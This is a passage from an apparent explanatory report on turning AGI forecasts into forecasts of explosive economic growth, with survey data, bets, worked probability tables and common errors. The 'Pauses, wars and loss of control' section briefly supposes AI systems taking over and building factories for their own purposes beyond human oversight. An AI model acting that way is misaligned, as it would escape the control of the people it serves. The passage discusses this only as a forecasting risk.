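| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 2.3 to 9.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 to 7.0 |
| Public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 2.5 to 7.1 |

Karger and colleagues summarise the experts' forecast under rapid AI progress as growth of around 4 percent by mid-century. The typical economist therefore expects growth to be below 5 percent almost two decades after AI surpasses people at most tasks. Even the AI experts' median forecast is only just above 5 percent.

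According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, many of the economists noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others expected shortages of power and chips, an ageing population, trade wars or political unrest to hold growth back. Some pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs that outweigh these obstacles.

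The economists' figures are consistent with strong bottlenecks. Annual growth of 3.5 percent instead of 2.5 percent would make the US economy about 25 percent larger by 2050. By the ceiling formula, an economy with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 would gain that much if about 40 percent of production, or roughly two thirds of paid work, became free. At an elasticity of 0.5, only 20 percent would have to become free. Economists who expect weaker bottlenecks must therefore expect people to leave much of what AI can do unused for 20 years.

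### How close the rapid scenario is to AGI

The rapid scenario is stricter than AGI in two ways. It includes physical work, and it requires AI to be as cheap as people, whereas the first AGI might cost far more than the workers it could replace. It is looser in another way, because AI has to surpass people at most cognitive tasks rather than essentially all of them. The few remaining tasks could hold output back.

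Respondents also had to choose which of the three scenarios was closest to the world they expected, so "rapid" covers everything from AI a little more than halfway between the moderate and rapid descriptions to AI far beyond human ability. Two respondents might both forecast growth of 3.5 percent, one imagining AI that still fails at many important jobs and the other imagining full AGI. The forecasts are best read as applying to AI near the level of AGI, and the 14 percent should not be treated as the economists' probability of AGI by 2030.

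The survey's two growth periods also leave out the years between them. The first ends before the rapid scenario's deadline, and the second starts 14 years after that deadline. If growth jumped to 15 percent in 2034 and then fell back, neither average would include the jump. The survey is therefore good evidence that economists do not expect lasting fast growth, but weaker evidence about when growth will first pass a threshold. Their emphasis on slow adoption suggests that most do not expect a jump in the 2030s either.

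### Whether people disagree about AI or about the economy

An economist's overall growth forecast is a weighted average:

**expected growth = sum of (probability of each scenario × growth expected in it).**

Two economists can disagree because they expect different AI progress, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. Karger and colleagues compare these two sources of disagreement using a variance decomposition, which divides the spread in forecasts into parts with different causes. They find that the experts' long-run disagreement comes more from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than from different beliefs about the pace of progress.

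A simple calculation helps explain why. A quarter of the economists put the chance of rapid progress at 7 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 20 percent or more. If two economists at 7 and 20 percent agree that rapid progress would add one percentage point to growth, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.13 points. If both instead put the chance at 14 percent, but one expects rapid progress to add nothing to growth and the other expects it to add five points, their forecasts differ by 0.7 points.

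The economist Tom Cunningham had argued that the pace of AI progress was the main source of disagreement. His compendium of published forecasts seems to support this. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. Twelve are below three percentage points and the other two are far higher. The low estimates mostly assume that AI does a limited amount of work:

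- The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group that analyses public policy, estimates 0.15 points. It assumes that generative AI changes about 10 percent of today's GDP, rising to perhaps 15 percent within two decades.
- Goldman Sachs estimates 1.5 points over the ten years after AI comes into wide use, and thinks AI could replace up to a quarter of current work.
- Korinek and Donghyun Suh get total growth of 18 percent a year in a scenario where machines can do everything within 20 years.
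- GATE produces 30 percent growth by 2035, with AI able to do most tasks within two decades.

But these studies differ in both their economic models and their assumptions about AI, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters more. The survey by Karger and colleagues is a better test because it gives everyone the same three scenarios. Still, respondents could imagine quite different kinds of AI within the rapid scenario, and some disagreement about AI would then look like disagreement about the economy.

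The compendium also mixes forecasts with results that depend on an assumption. Ege Erdil, who led the GATE paper, has written that he does not personally expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a chart by Cunningham that divides forecasters into two groups. Economists and official institutions almost all expect AI to add less than 3 percent a year to growth. "AI insiders" expect much more, in some cases as much as 30 percent. Amodei forecasts 10 to 15 percent, which is about two to three times what the surveyed AI experts expect in the late 2040s even if progress is rapid. The company leaders and researchers who make the best-known predictions are therefore not typical of people who work on AI.

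The groups already disagreed before today's AI systems existed. The 2022 tournament included 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts. The median superforecaster gave a 5 percent chance that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in at least one year before 2100, and the median AI expert gave 25 percent. The tournament rewarded participants for clear explanations and for accurately predicting the other group's answers. After they exchanged arguments, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5 percent and the experts' stayed at 25 percent.

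The organisers then asked 22 people with opposing views of AI to spend 20 to 80 hours studying one another's arguments. Their forecasts did not converge either. Asterisk attributes this to weak arguments on both sides, which lead people to reasonably keep their initial beliefs. If so, more discussion is unlikely to settle the size of the gap until there is better economic evidence.

### A bet on growth by 2033

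Five people have bet their own money on growth of 15 percent, a threshold that the typical economist considers very unlikely. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms they agreed in August 2026:

| Bets on fast growth | Stake | Bets against | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
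| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

The fast-growth side wins if US output per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above its highest level in any quarter up to a year earlier. Only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics start including AI systems. The winner's payment will be adjusted for inflation.

At the bet's four-to-one odds, a dollar staked on fast growth gains 4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1 dollars on average, where *p* is the probability of fast growth. The bet is therefore worth taking if *p* is above 20 percent, and the other side is worth taking if *p* is lower.

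This makes 20 percent a boundary between the two sides' beliefs rather than anyone's forecast. Three bets among five people are also too few to establish a market price. Money may be worth less to the winners if fast growth has already made everyone rich, and nobody will collect if AI causes a catastrophe. Someone who cares only about the money might therefore bet on fast growth only if they thought its chance was well above 20 percent. This matters less for MacAskill, because Moll would pay any winnings to a charity that works on AI safety or related risks.

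The bet does not mention AGI, but its deadline limits how long growth can lag behind AGI if the fast-growth side is to win. If AGI arrives in mid-2030, growth must pass 15 percent within three and a half years. Moll and Imas already see an explosion in AI's abilities, so Moll's side of the bet depends on bottlenecks and slow adoption more than on slow AI progress.

Matthew Barnett, who wrote the Metaculus question on 30 percent growth, made an earlier bet with Ted Sanders at the same odds. According to *Explosive Growth Bet*, Barnett wins if world output or world energy use exceeds 130 percent of its previous yearly peak before January 2043, and Sanders wins otherwise. They set the stakes in shares of a US stock market fund, so the payment will grow if AI makes companies much more valuable. Because Barnett can win on energy use alone, the odds are not a direct estimate of the chance of explosive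 economic growth.

### Which forecasters have been right so far

Past accuracy gives some guidance about whom to trust. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they predicted for the next six months typically took six to 18 months.

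| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32 percent by the end of 2026 (Todd, who expected more than most) | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80 percent of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4 percent by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7 percent |
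| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

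Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared predictions with results on five tests related to AI research and found that the median forecast was mostly close. On one set of machine-learning problems, forecasters expected a score of 1.1, and the best system reached 1.13. On a test of fixing real software problems, they expected 88 percent, and the result was 80.9 percent.

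Todd's comparison covers AI's abilities, its use and company revenue, so it cannot show who is right about economic growth. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. But a model in which growth accelerates just before AGI could have produced the same forecast for 2026, so the forecasters' accuracy is little evidence for one side over the other.

The record suggests that economists and superforecasters underestimated the probability of rapid AI progress, but correcting that alone would raise their growth forecasts only slightly. The economists' median forecasts imply growth of about 2.3 percent in the late 2040s without rapid progress and 3.5 percent with it. Raising the probability of rapid progress from 14 to 50 percent would lift their overall forecast from 2.5 to about 2.9 percent.

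Evidence that AI is advancing faster than expected is therefore a strong reason to expect AGI sooner, but a weaker reason to expect growth to accelerate sooner, because faster research does not by itself remove bottlenecks or make firms reorganise more quickly. A forecaster who moves the AGI date three years earlier and the growth date one year earlier makes the conversion gap two years more positive.

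## Converting an AGI forecast into a growth forecast, and back

A forecaster who has a date for AGI can turn it into a date for faster growth in six steps:

1. Write down what AI must be able to do to count as AGI, and what growth rate, in which economy, counts as an acceleration.
2. Choose a lead, the number of years before AGI at which AI could push growth past that rate if people used it fully.
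3. Choose a lag, the number of years until that growth appears in measured output.
4. Subtract the lead from the AGI date and add the lag.
5. Estimate the chance that growth never passes the threshold.
6. Repeat with other plausible leads, lags and AGI dates, weight the results, and report the chance of an acceleration by each year.

### A worked example

Suppose AGI arrives in 2030 and we want to know when world output will first grow by more than 30 percent. The table shows three possible cases. The leads, lags and weights are illustrative, though a lead of two years is close to Davidson's original median.

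| Case | Lead | Lag | Growth passes 30 percent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick adoption | 2 | 1 | 2029 | 40 percent |
| Slow adoption | 2 | 6 | 2034 | 35 percent |
| Permanent bottlenecks | none | none | never | 25 percent |

Growth reaches 30 percent one year before AGI if adoption is quick, and four years after AGI if adoption is slow. If bottlenecks are permanent, growth peaks below 30 percent, so there is no date to forecast.

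The slow case assumes that AGI itself takes at least four years to have its effect. If AGI spread within two years, growth would pass 30 percent in 2032 instead of 2034.

Adding up the weights gives a 40 percent chance that growth passes 30 percent by 2029 and a 75 percent chance by 2034, so the median date is 2034. The other 25 percent is the weight on permanent bottlenecks. Leaving them out because they have no date would raise the weight on quick adoption to 53 percent (40/75) and move the median to 2029, five years earlier. If permanent bottlenecks had a weight above 50 percent, there would be no median date.

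When the possible dates are far apart, a small change in the weights can also move the median by years. Raising the weight on quick adoption from 40 to 51 percent would move it from 2034 to 2029. The chances by 2029 and by 2034 are more informative than any single date.

The lead is longer for a threshold of 5 percent growth. Davidson's results suggest four to five years if AGI is easy to build, but that would mean the AI of 2025 or 2026 could already produce 5 percent world growth if people used it fully. Three years is a more cautious choice.

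Permanent bottlenecks no longer prevent growth from reaching the 5 percent threshold. Even at an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, growth can reach it if the gains from automating cognitive work arrive within nine years. But this requires more capable AI, so the lead in that case is only two years.

| Case | Lead | Lag | Growth passes 5 percent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick adoption | 3 | 1 | 2028 | 40 percent |
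| Permanent bottlenecks | 2 | 1 | 2029 | 25 percent |
| Slow adoption | 3 | 6 | 2033 | 35 percent |

The chance that growth passes 5 percent is now 40 percent by 2028 and 65 percent by 2029, so the median is 2029. The median date for faster growth is therefore one year before AGI if the threshold is 5 percent, and four years after AGI if it is 30 percent.

### Allowing for doubt about AGI and about growth

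The AGI date is uncertain too, and the uncertainty is usually lopsided. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecast when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Eli Lifland gave this a 10 percent chance by June 2027, 50 percent by January 2030 and 90 percent by October 2070. His median is less than three years after the 10 percent date but about 40 years before the 90 percent date. Converting only the median of such a forecast would leave out the long tail of late dates.

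Doubt about whether growth will follow AGI also pushes back the median date for growth. In *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a 2025 conversation with Erdil, Matthew Barnett expected that in 10 to 15 years AI would be capable of producing 30 percent growth, but he was only 70 to 80 percent sure that it would actually do so. His median for 30 percent growth was therefore about 20 years away, or slightly more.

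Leaving out any lag, the calculation is

**chance of growth by a given year = chance of capable AI by that year × chance that growth follows.**

If there is a 75 percent chance that faster growth follows AGI, the median date for faster growth is the date by which AGI is 67 percent likely, because 75 percent of 67 percent is about 50 percent. In a forecast with a long tail, that date can be many years after the median date for AGI. If the chance that faster growth follows is below 50 percent, faster growth has no median date, however soon AGI arrives.

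### Converting the AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts advanced AI, brought its dates much closer on 10 November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two milestones:

- **Superhuman AI researcher.** A company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world without AI. The forecasters all think this will probably happen in 2027.
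- **Top-expert-dominating AI.** AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. The forecasters give this a 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028.

Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The main evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI has sped up progress there to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4 percent. In most of their simple extrapolations, the superhuman AI researcher arrives between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

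To convert the forecast, we first need to match the definitions. AGI only has to equal skilled people, so it should arrive no later than AI that beats the best experts. The calculation below treats the two as the same, which may make the AGI date slightly late. It sets the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at 50 percent, the middle of the forecasters' range. The other inputs are illustrative.

| AGI arrives | Chance | Lead | 30 percent growth with a 2-year lag | 30 percent growth with an 8-year lag |
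|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50 percent | 0 | 2029 | 2035 |
| 2031 | 30 percent | 1 | 2032 | 2038 |
| 2045 | 20 percent | 5 | 2042 | 2048 |

The lead of growth acceleration over AGI depends on when AGI arrives. If it arrives in 2027, a one-year lead would require the AI of 2026 to be able to produce 30 percent world growth, which is hard to believe. A date as late as 2045 probably means a few tasks are very hard to automate, which lengthens the lead.

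The range of lags reflects a large disagreement about robots. Kokotajlo wrote in early 2025 that he expected AGI around 2027 and a self-replicating economy run by robots about four years later. Growth would pass 30 percent well before that economy was complete. The person Cotra interviewed in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects 10 to 20 years between the first fully capable humanoid robot and a world with 100 million or more of them.

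Keeping the earlier weights of 40 percent for quick adoption, 35 percent for slow adoption and 25 percent for permanent bottlenecks gives the following forecast:

| By the end of | Chance that world growth has passed 30 percent |
|---|---|
| 2029 | 20 percent |
| 2032 | 32 percent |
| 2035 | 49.5 percent |
| 2038 | 60 percent |
| 2042 | 68 percent |
| 2048 | 75 percent |

An even chance of AGI by the end of 2027 therefore becomes a roughly even chance of 30 percent growth by the end of 2035. The result depends at least as much on how quickly the economy adopts AGI as on when AGI arrives. Raising the chance of AGI by 2027 from 35 to 65 percent, the span of the forecasters' range, raises the chance of 30 percent growth by 2029 from 14 to 26 percent. Raising the weight on quick adoption from 20 to 60 percent raises the same chance from 10 to 30 percent.

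If AGI arrived by the end of 2027, growth probably would not accelerate first, even with a threshold of 5 percent, because world growth would have to rise from about 3 percent to more than 5 percent during 2027.

Some critics would start from a lower chance of early AGI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's findings concern AI research and are not evidence that AI will soon master all other expert work, where training data may be harder to collect. This objection also matters for growth, because AI researchers are a tiny part of the workforce.

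Tadepalli also doubts that AI has made Anthropic's researchers as productive as they report. If AI made each of them seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40 percent of staff, which Tadepalli converts into a speed-up of about 1.3 times. But OpenAI asked them to compare its newest AI with an older model rather than with no AI, so the 1.3 figure understates AI's total benefit.

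Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. A reader persuaded by these doubts might put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at 20 percent. The chance of 30 percent growth by 2029 would then fall from 20 to 8 percent.

The AGI forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, so it needs a separate correction for the chance of one. If there is a one in four chance that a slowdown keeps AGI from arriving in 2027, the chance of AGI by then falls from 50 to 37.5 percent, and the chance of 30 percent growth by 2029 falls from 20 to 15 percent.

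Nardo (2026) observes in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the best-known AI forecasters have a much better record on technical progress than on politics and the economy. Even someone who trusts those forecasters' AGI dates should therefore use a wide range for the lag and for the chance of a slowdown.

### What normal growth implies about AGI

The conversion also works in reverse, from growth to AGI. Normal growth today is evidence that AGI is not close if growth speeds up before AGI arrives, but it isn't evidence either way if growth speeds up only afterwards.

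Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives within three years, and a 50% chance that growth accelerates before AGI rather than after it. The four combinations are then equally likely. The table gives an illustrative probability of seeing normal growth today for each.

| | AGI within three years | AGI later |
|---|---|---|
| Growth comes before AGI | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Growth comes after AGI | 0.9 | 0.9 |

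Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new chance of AGI within three years. Because the combinations start out equally likely, the formula reduces to the sum of the entries in the left column divided by the sum of all the entries:

- A forecaster who is sure that growth comes first uses only the top row and gets 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.9) = 18 percent.
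- A forecaster who is sure that growth comes later uses only the bottom row and gets 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.9) = 50 percent, the same as before.
- A forecaster who gives the two views equal weight gets (0.2 + 0.9) ÷ (0.2 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9) = 38 percent.

The last answer is higher than 34 percent, the simple average of 18 and 50, because normal growth is also evidence against the view that growth comes first. That evidence lowers the weight on that view from 50 to 38 percent.

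The value of 0.2 is probably too low for the present. If the lead is four years and the lag is two, growth passes 5 percent only two years before AGI, so normal growth three years before AGI would not be surprising. If the value is 0.7, even someone certain that growth comes first would lower their probability of AGI within three years only from 50 to 44 percent. Growth below 30 percent is even weaker evidence against AGI being near, because growth may not reach that rate until the final year before AGI, or later.

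A real acceleration would be much stronger evidence. The same table implies an 80 percent chance of fast growth if AGI is near and growth comes first, and a 10 percent chance in each of the other three combinations. A forecaster who saw fast growth and had ruled out a building boom would raise their estimate of the chance of AGI within three years from 50 to 82 percent.

AI companies' revenue can give an earlier signal than GDP, because it can grow many times over while total output hardly changes. Ege Erdil told Barnett that revenue had changed his mind more than AI's progress in mathematics or programming. In 2023 he thought leading AI companies might earn 30 to 100 billion dollars a year within a decade. By early 2025, his median forecast for AI that can do any remote job had fallen from 40 years to 30. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached 100 billion dollars in annualised revenue by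 July 2026.

### Common errors

**Forecasters can confuse what AI can do with what people use it for.** The same milestone can have a different date for each. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI can do about half of cognitive work at the start of 2028, but people use it for about half only at the start of 2030. A forecaster who starts from 2030 and adds two years for adoption counts the delay twice.

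**Mixing US and world growth.** The sign of this error is a growth rate given without naming the economy. Erdil proposed a threshold of 5 percent for two years in a row without specifying US or world growth, so his median of about 35 years is hard to compare with other forecasts. If US output grew by 30 percent and the rest of the world's by 3 percent, world output would grow by less than 10 percent.

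**Subtracting one median from another.** Erdil's medians in 2025 were about 30 years for AI that can do any remote job and 35 years for 5 percent growth. It is tempting to conclude that he expected a gap of five years. But the difference between two medians can even have the wrong sign, as in this example with three equally likely outcomes:

| Outcome | AGI | Growth passes the threshold | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
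| AI progress outruns adoption | 2028 | 2036 | +8 |
| Steady progress and quick adoption | 2032 | 2031 | −1 |
| A few hard tasks delay AGI | 2040 | 2035 | −5 |
| Median | 2032 | 2035 | −1 |

Subtracting the median dates gives +3, which would mean that AGI comes first, but growth comes first in two of the three outcomes. A forecaster can avoid this error by calculating the gap in each outcome and then taking the median of those gaps.

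The two dates also affect each other. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* reports that Lifland's date for top-expert-dominating AI was a year and a half earlier than the date from his group's model, partly because the model omits automation of the wider economy. If early growth funds more chips and research, it brings AGI forward. Treating the dates as independent then overstates the uncertainty in the gap between them. If each date has a standard deviation of five years, the gap's standard deviation is 7.1 years when the dates are independent and 2.2 years when their correlation is 0.9.

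**Treating a growth forecast as an AGI forecast.** A person can think fast growth is unlikely because AGI seems distant or because bottlenecks seem strong. Hadshar reports that in the survey after the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 13 percent chance to AGI by 2070 but only a 3.8 percent chance to a year of world growth above 15 percent by then. The experts gave 25 and 16 percent. Reading the superforecasters' growth forecast as their AGI forecast would understate the chance they gave to AGI by more than two-thirds.

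The survey also shows that naming a milestone can change experts' forecasts. Their median probability of such growth by 2070 was 16 percent when it was labeled "transformative AI", but their median for the same growth by 2100, without the label, was 10 percent. The chance by 2100 cannot be lower than the chance by 2070, so the wording must have affected at least one of the answers.

**Using the same gap for every threshold** produces a forecast that jumps from normal to explosive growth in a single year. With AGI in 2030 and a gap of −1 at every threshold, growth would pass 5, 15 and 30 percent all in 2029. Davidson's original medians for 5 and 30 percent growth are almost six years apart.

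A growth forecast can mistakenly leave out the outcomes in which faster growth never shows up in the data. For example, a forecaster might give a 20 percent chance to human extinction from AI, yet assign probabilities to dates for faster growth that add up to 100 percent. Pauses, wars and loss of human control can all keep faster growth from showing up, though they affect the dates of AGI and faster growth differently.

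### Pauses, wars and loss of control

A pause in AI development can reverse the order of the two events without preventing either. In the slow-adoption case at a threshold of 30 percent, AI becomes capable enough for such growth in 2028, AGI arrives in 2030, and growth passes the threshold in 2034. If governments halted the development of stronger AI for ten years from 2029 but let firms keep using existing AI, AGI would arrive in 2040, while growth would still pass 30 percent in 2034. The gap would change from +4 to −6 years. A pause that began before 2028 would also delay growth, and a permanent one could prevent it.

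A war could destroy chip factories and power stations, which would delay both AGI and growth. Rebuilding would bring fast growth, but a recovery to earlier levels of output does not count as explosive growth.

Loss of control could make the growth date meaningless. Mowshowitz distinguishes between the arrival of an AI system, its effects on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, a visible takeover, and the death of everyone. If AI systems took over and built factories for their own purposes, production could grow enormously with no statistical agency left to record it. If they did not trade with people, there might also be no market prices from which to calculate GDP.

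Some forecasters therefore use energy consumption as a milestone, because machines need energy whether or not their output is sold. The Metaculus question *In what year will world energy consumption first exceed 130%* applies the usual test for explosive growth to energy, asking when consumption will be more than 30 percent above its earlier peak. In December 2024, its 39 forecasters gave a median of 2082, with the middle half of the probability between 2040 and 2196.

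In August 2025, 28 forecasters on another question, Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity’s energy consumption?* (2024), gave a median of 422,000 terawatt-hours. According to Metaculus' *What will be world per capita primary energy consumption* (2022), the world recently used about 21,400 kilowatt-hours per person, or roughly 170,000 terawatt-hours for eight billion people. The forecast is about two and a half times that. If the whole increase came in the five years after AGI, energy use would grow by about 20 percent a year.

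That is about twice the economic growth that Metaculus forecasters expected in mid-2025 for five years after AGI. Forecasters may have been imagining worlds where machines use energy in ways GDP does not capture, but with so few forecasters the difference could also be chance. The middle half of the February 2025 Metaculus forecast also ranged widely, from 232,000 to 1.65 million terawatt-hours, which implies growth of 6 to 57 percent a year by the same calculation.

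A more extreme milestone shows how much people can disagree about the gap. *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue between Habryka, Cotra and colleagues, includes forecasts of when AI could replace 99 percent of fully remote jobs and when energy use would be a thousand times greater. The median forecast for remote jobs was 4 years away for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil. For energy use, Kokotajlo's median was 2031 and Erdil's was 2177. The gap between the two milestones is therefore about four years in Kokotajlo's forecast and more than a century in Erdil's.

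A thousandfold increase in energy use is also a much later stage than the start of explosive growth. If energy use grew 30 percent a year, the increase would take 26 years. To go from an ordinary level in 2027 to a thousand times as much in 2031, energy use would have to multiply by more than five every year.

Measuring energy use instead of output helps in only some of the cases where growth never registers in output. It would capture an AI takeover followed by rapid construction, but not a permanent pause, a war that ends AI development, or a catastrophe after which machines build nothing. It can also miss a real economic acceleration if better technology lets output grow much faster than energy use.

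A forecast of measured growth should therefore give these outcomes a separate probability. In the 30 percent example with AGI in 2030, a 20 percent chance that catastrophe prevents growth from ever registering would reduce the chance that it registers by 2029 from 40 to 32 percent, and by 2034 from 75 to 60 percent. The median would still be 2034. If the chance of catastrophe were above one third, the chance of growth would never reach 50 percent, and the forecast would have no median date even though AGI arrives in 2030.
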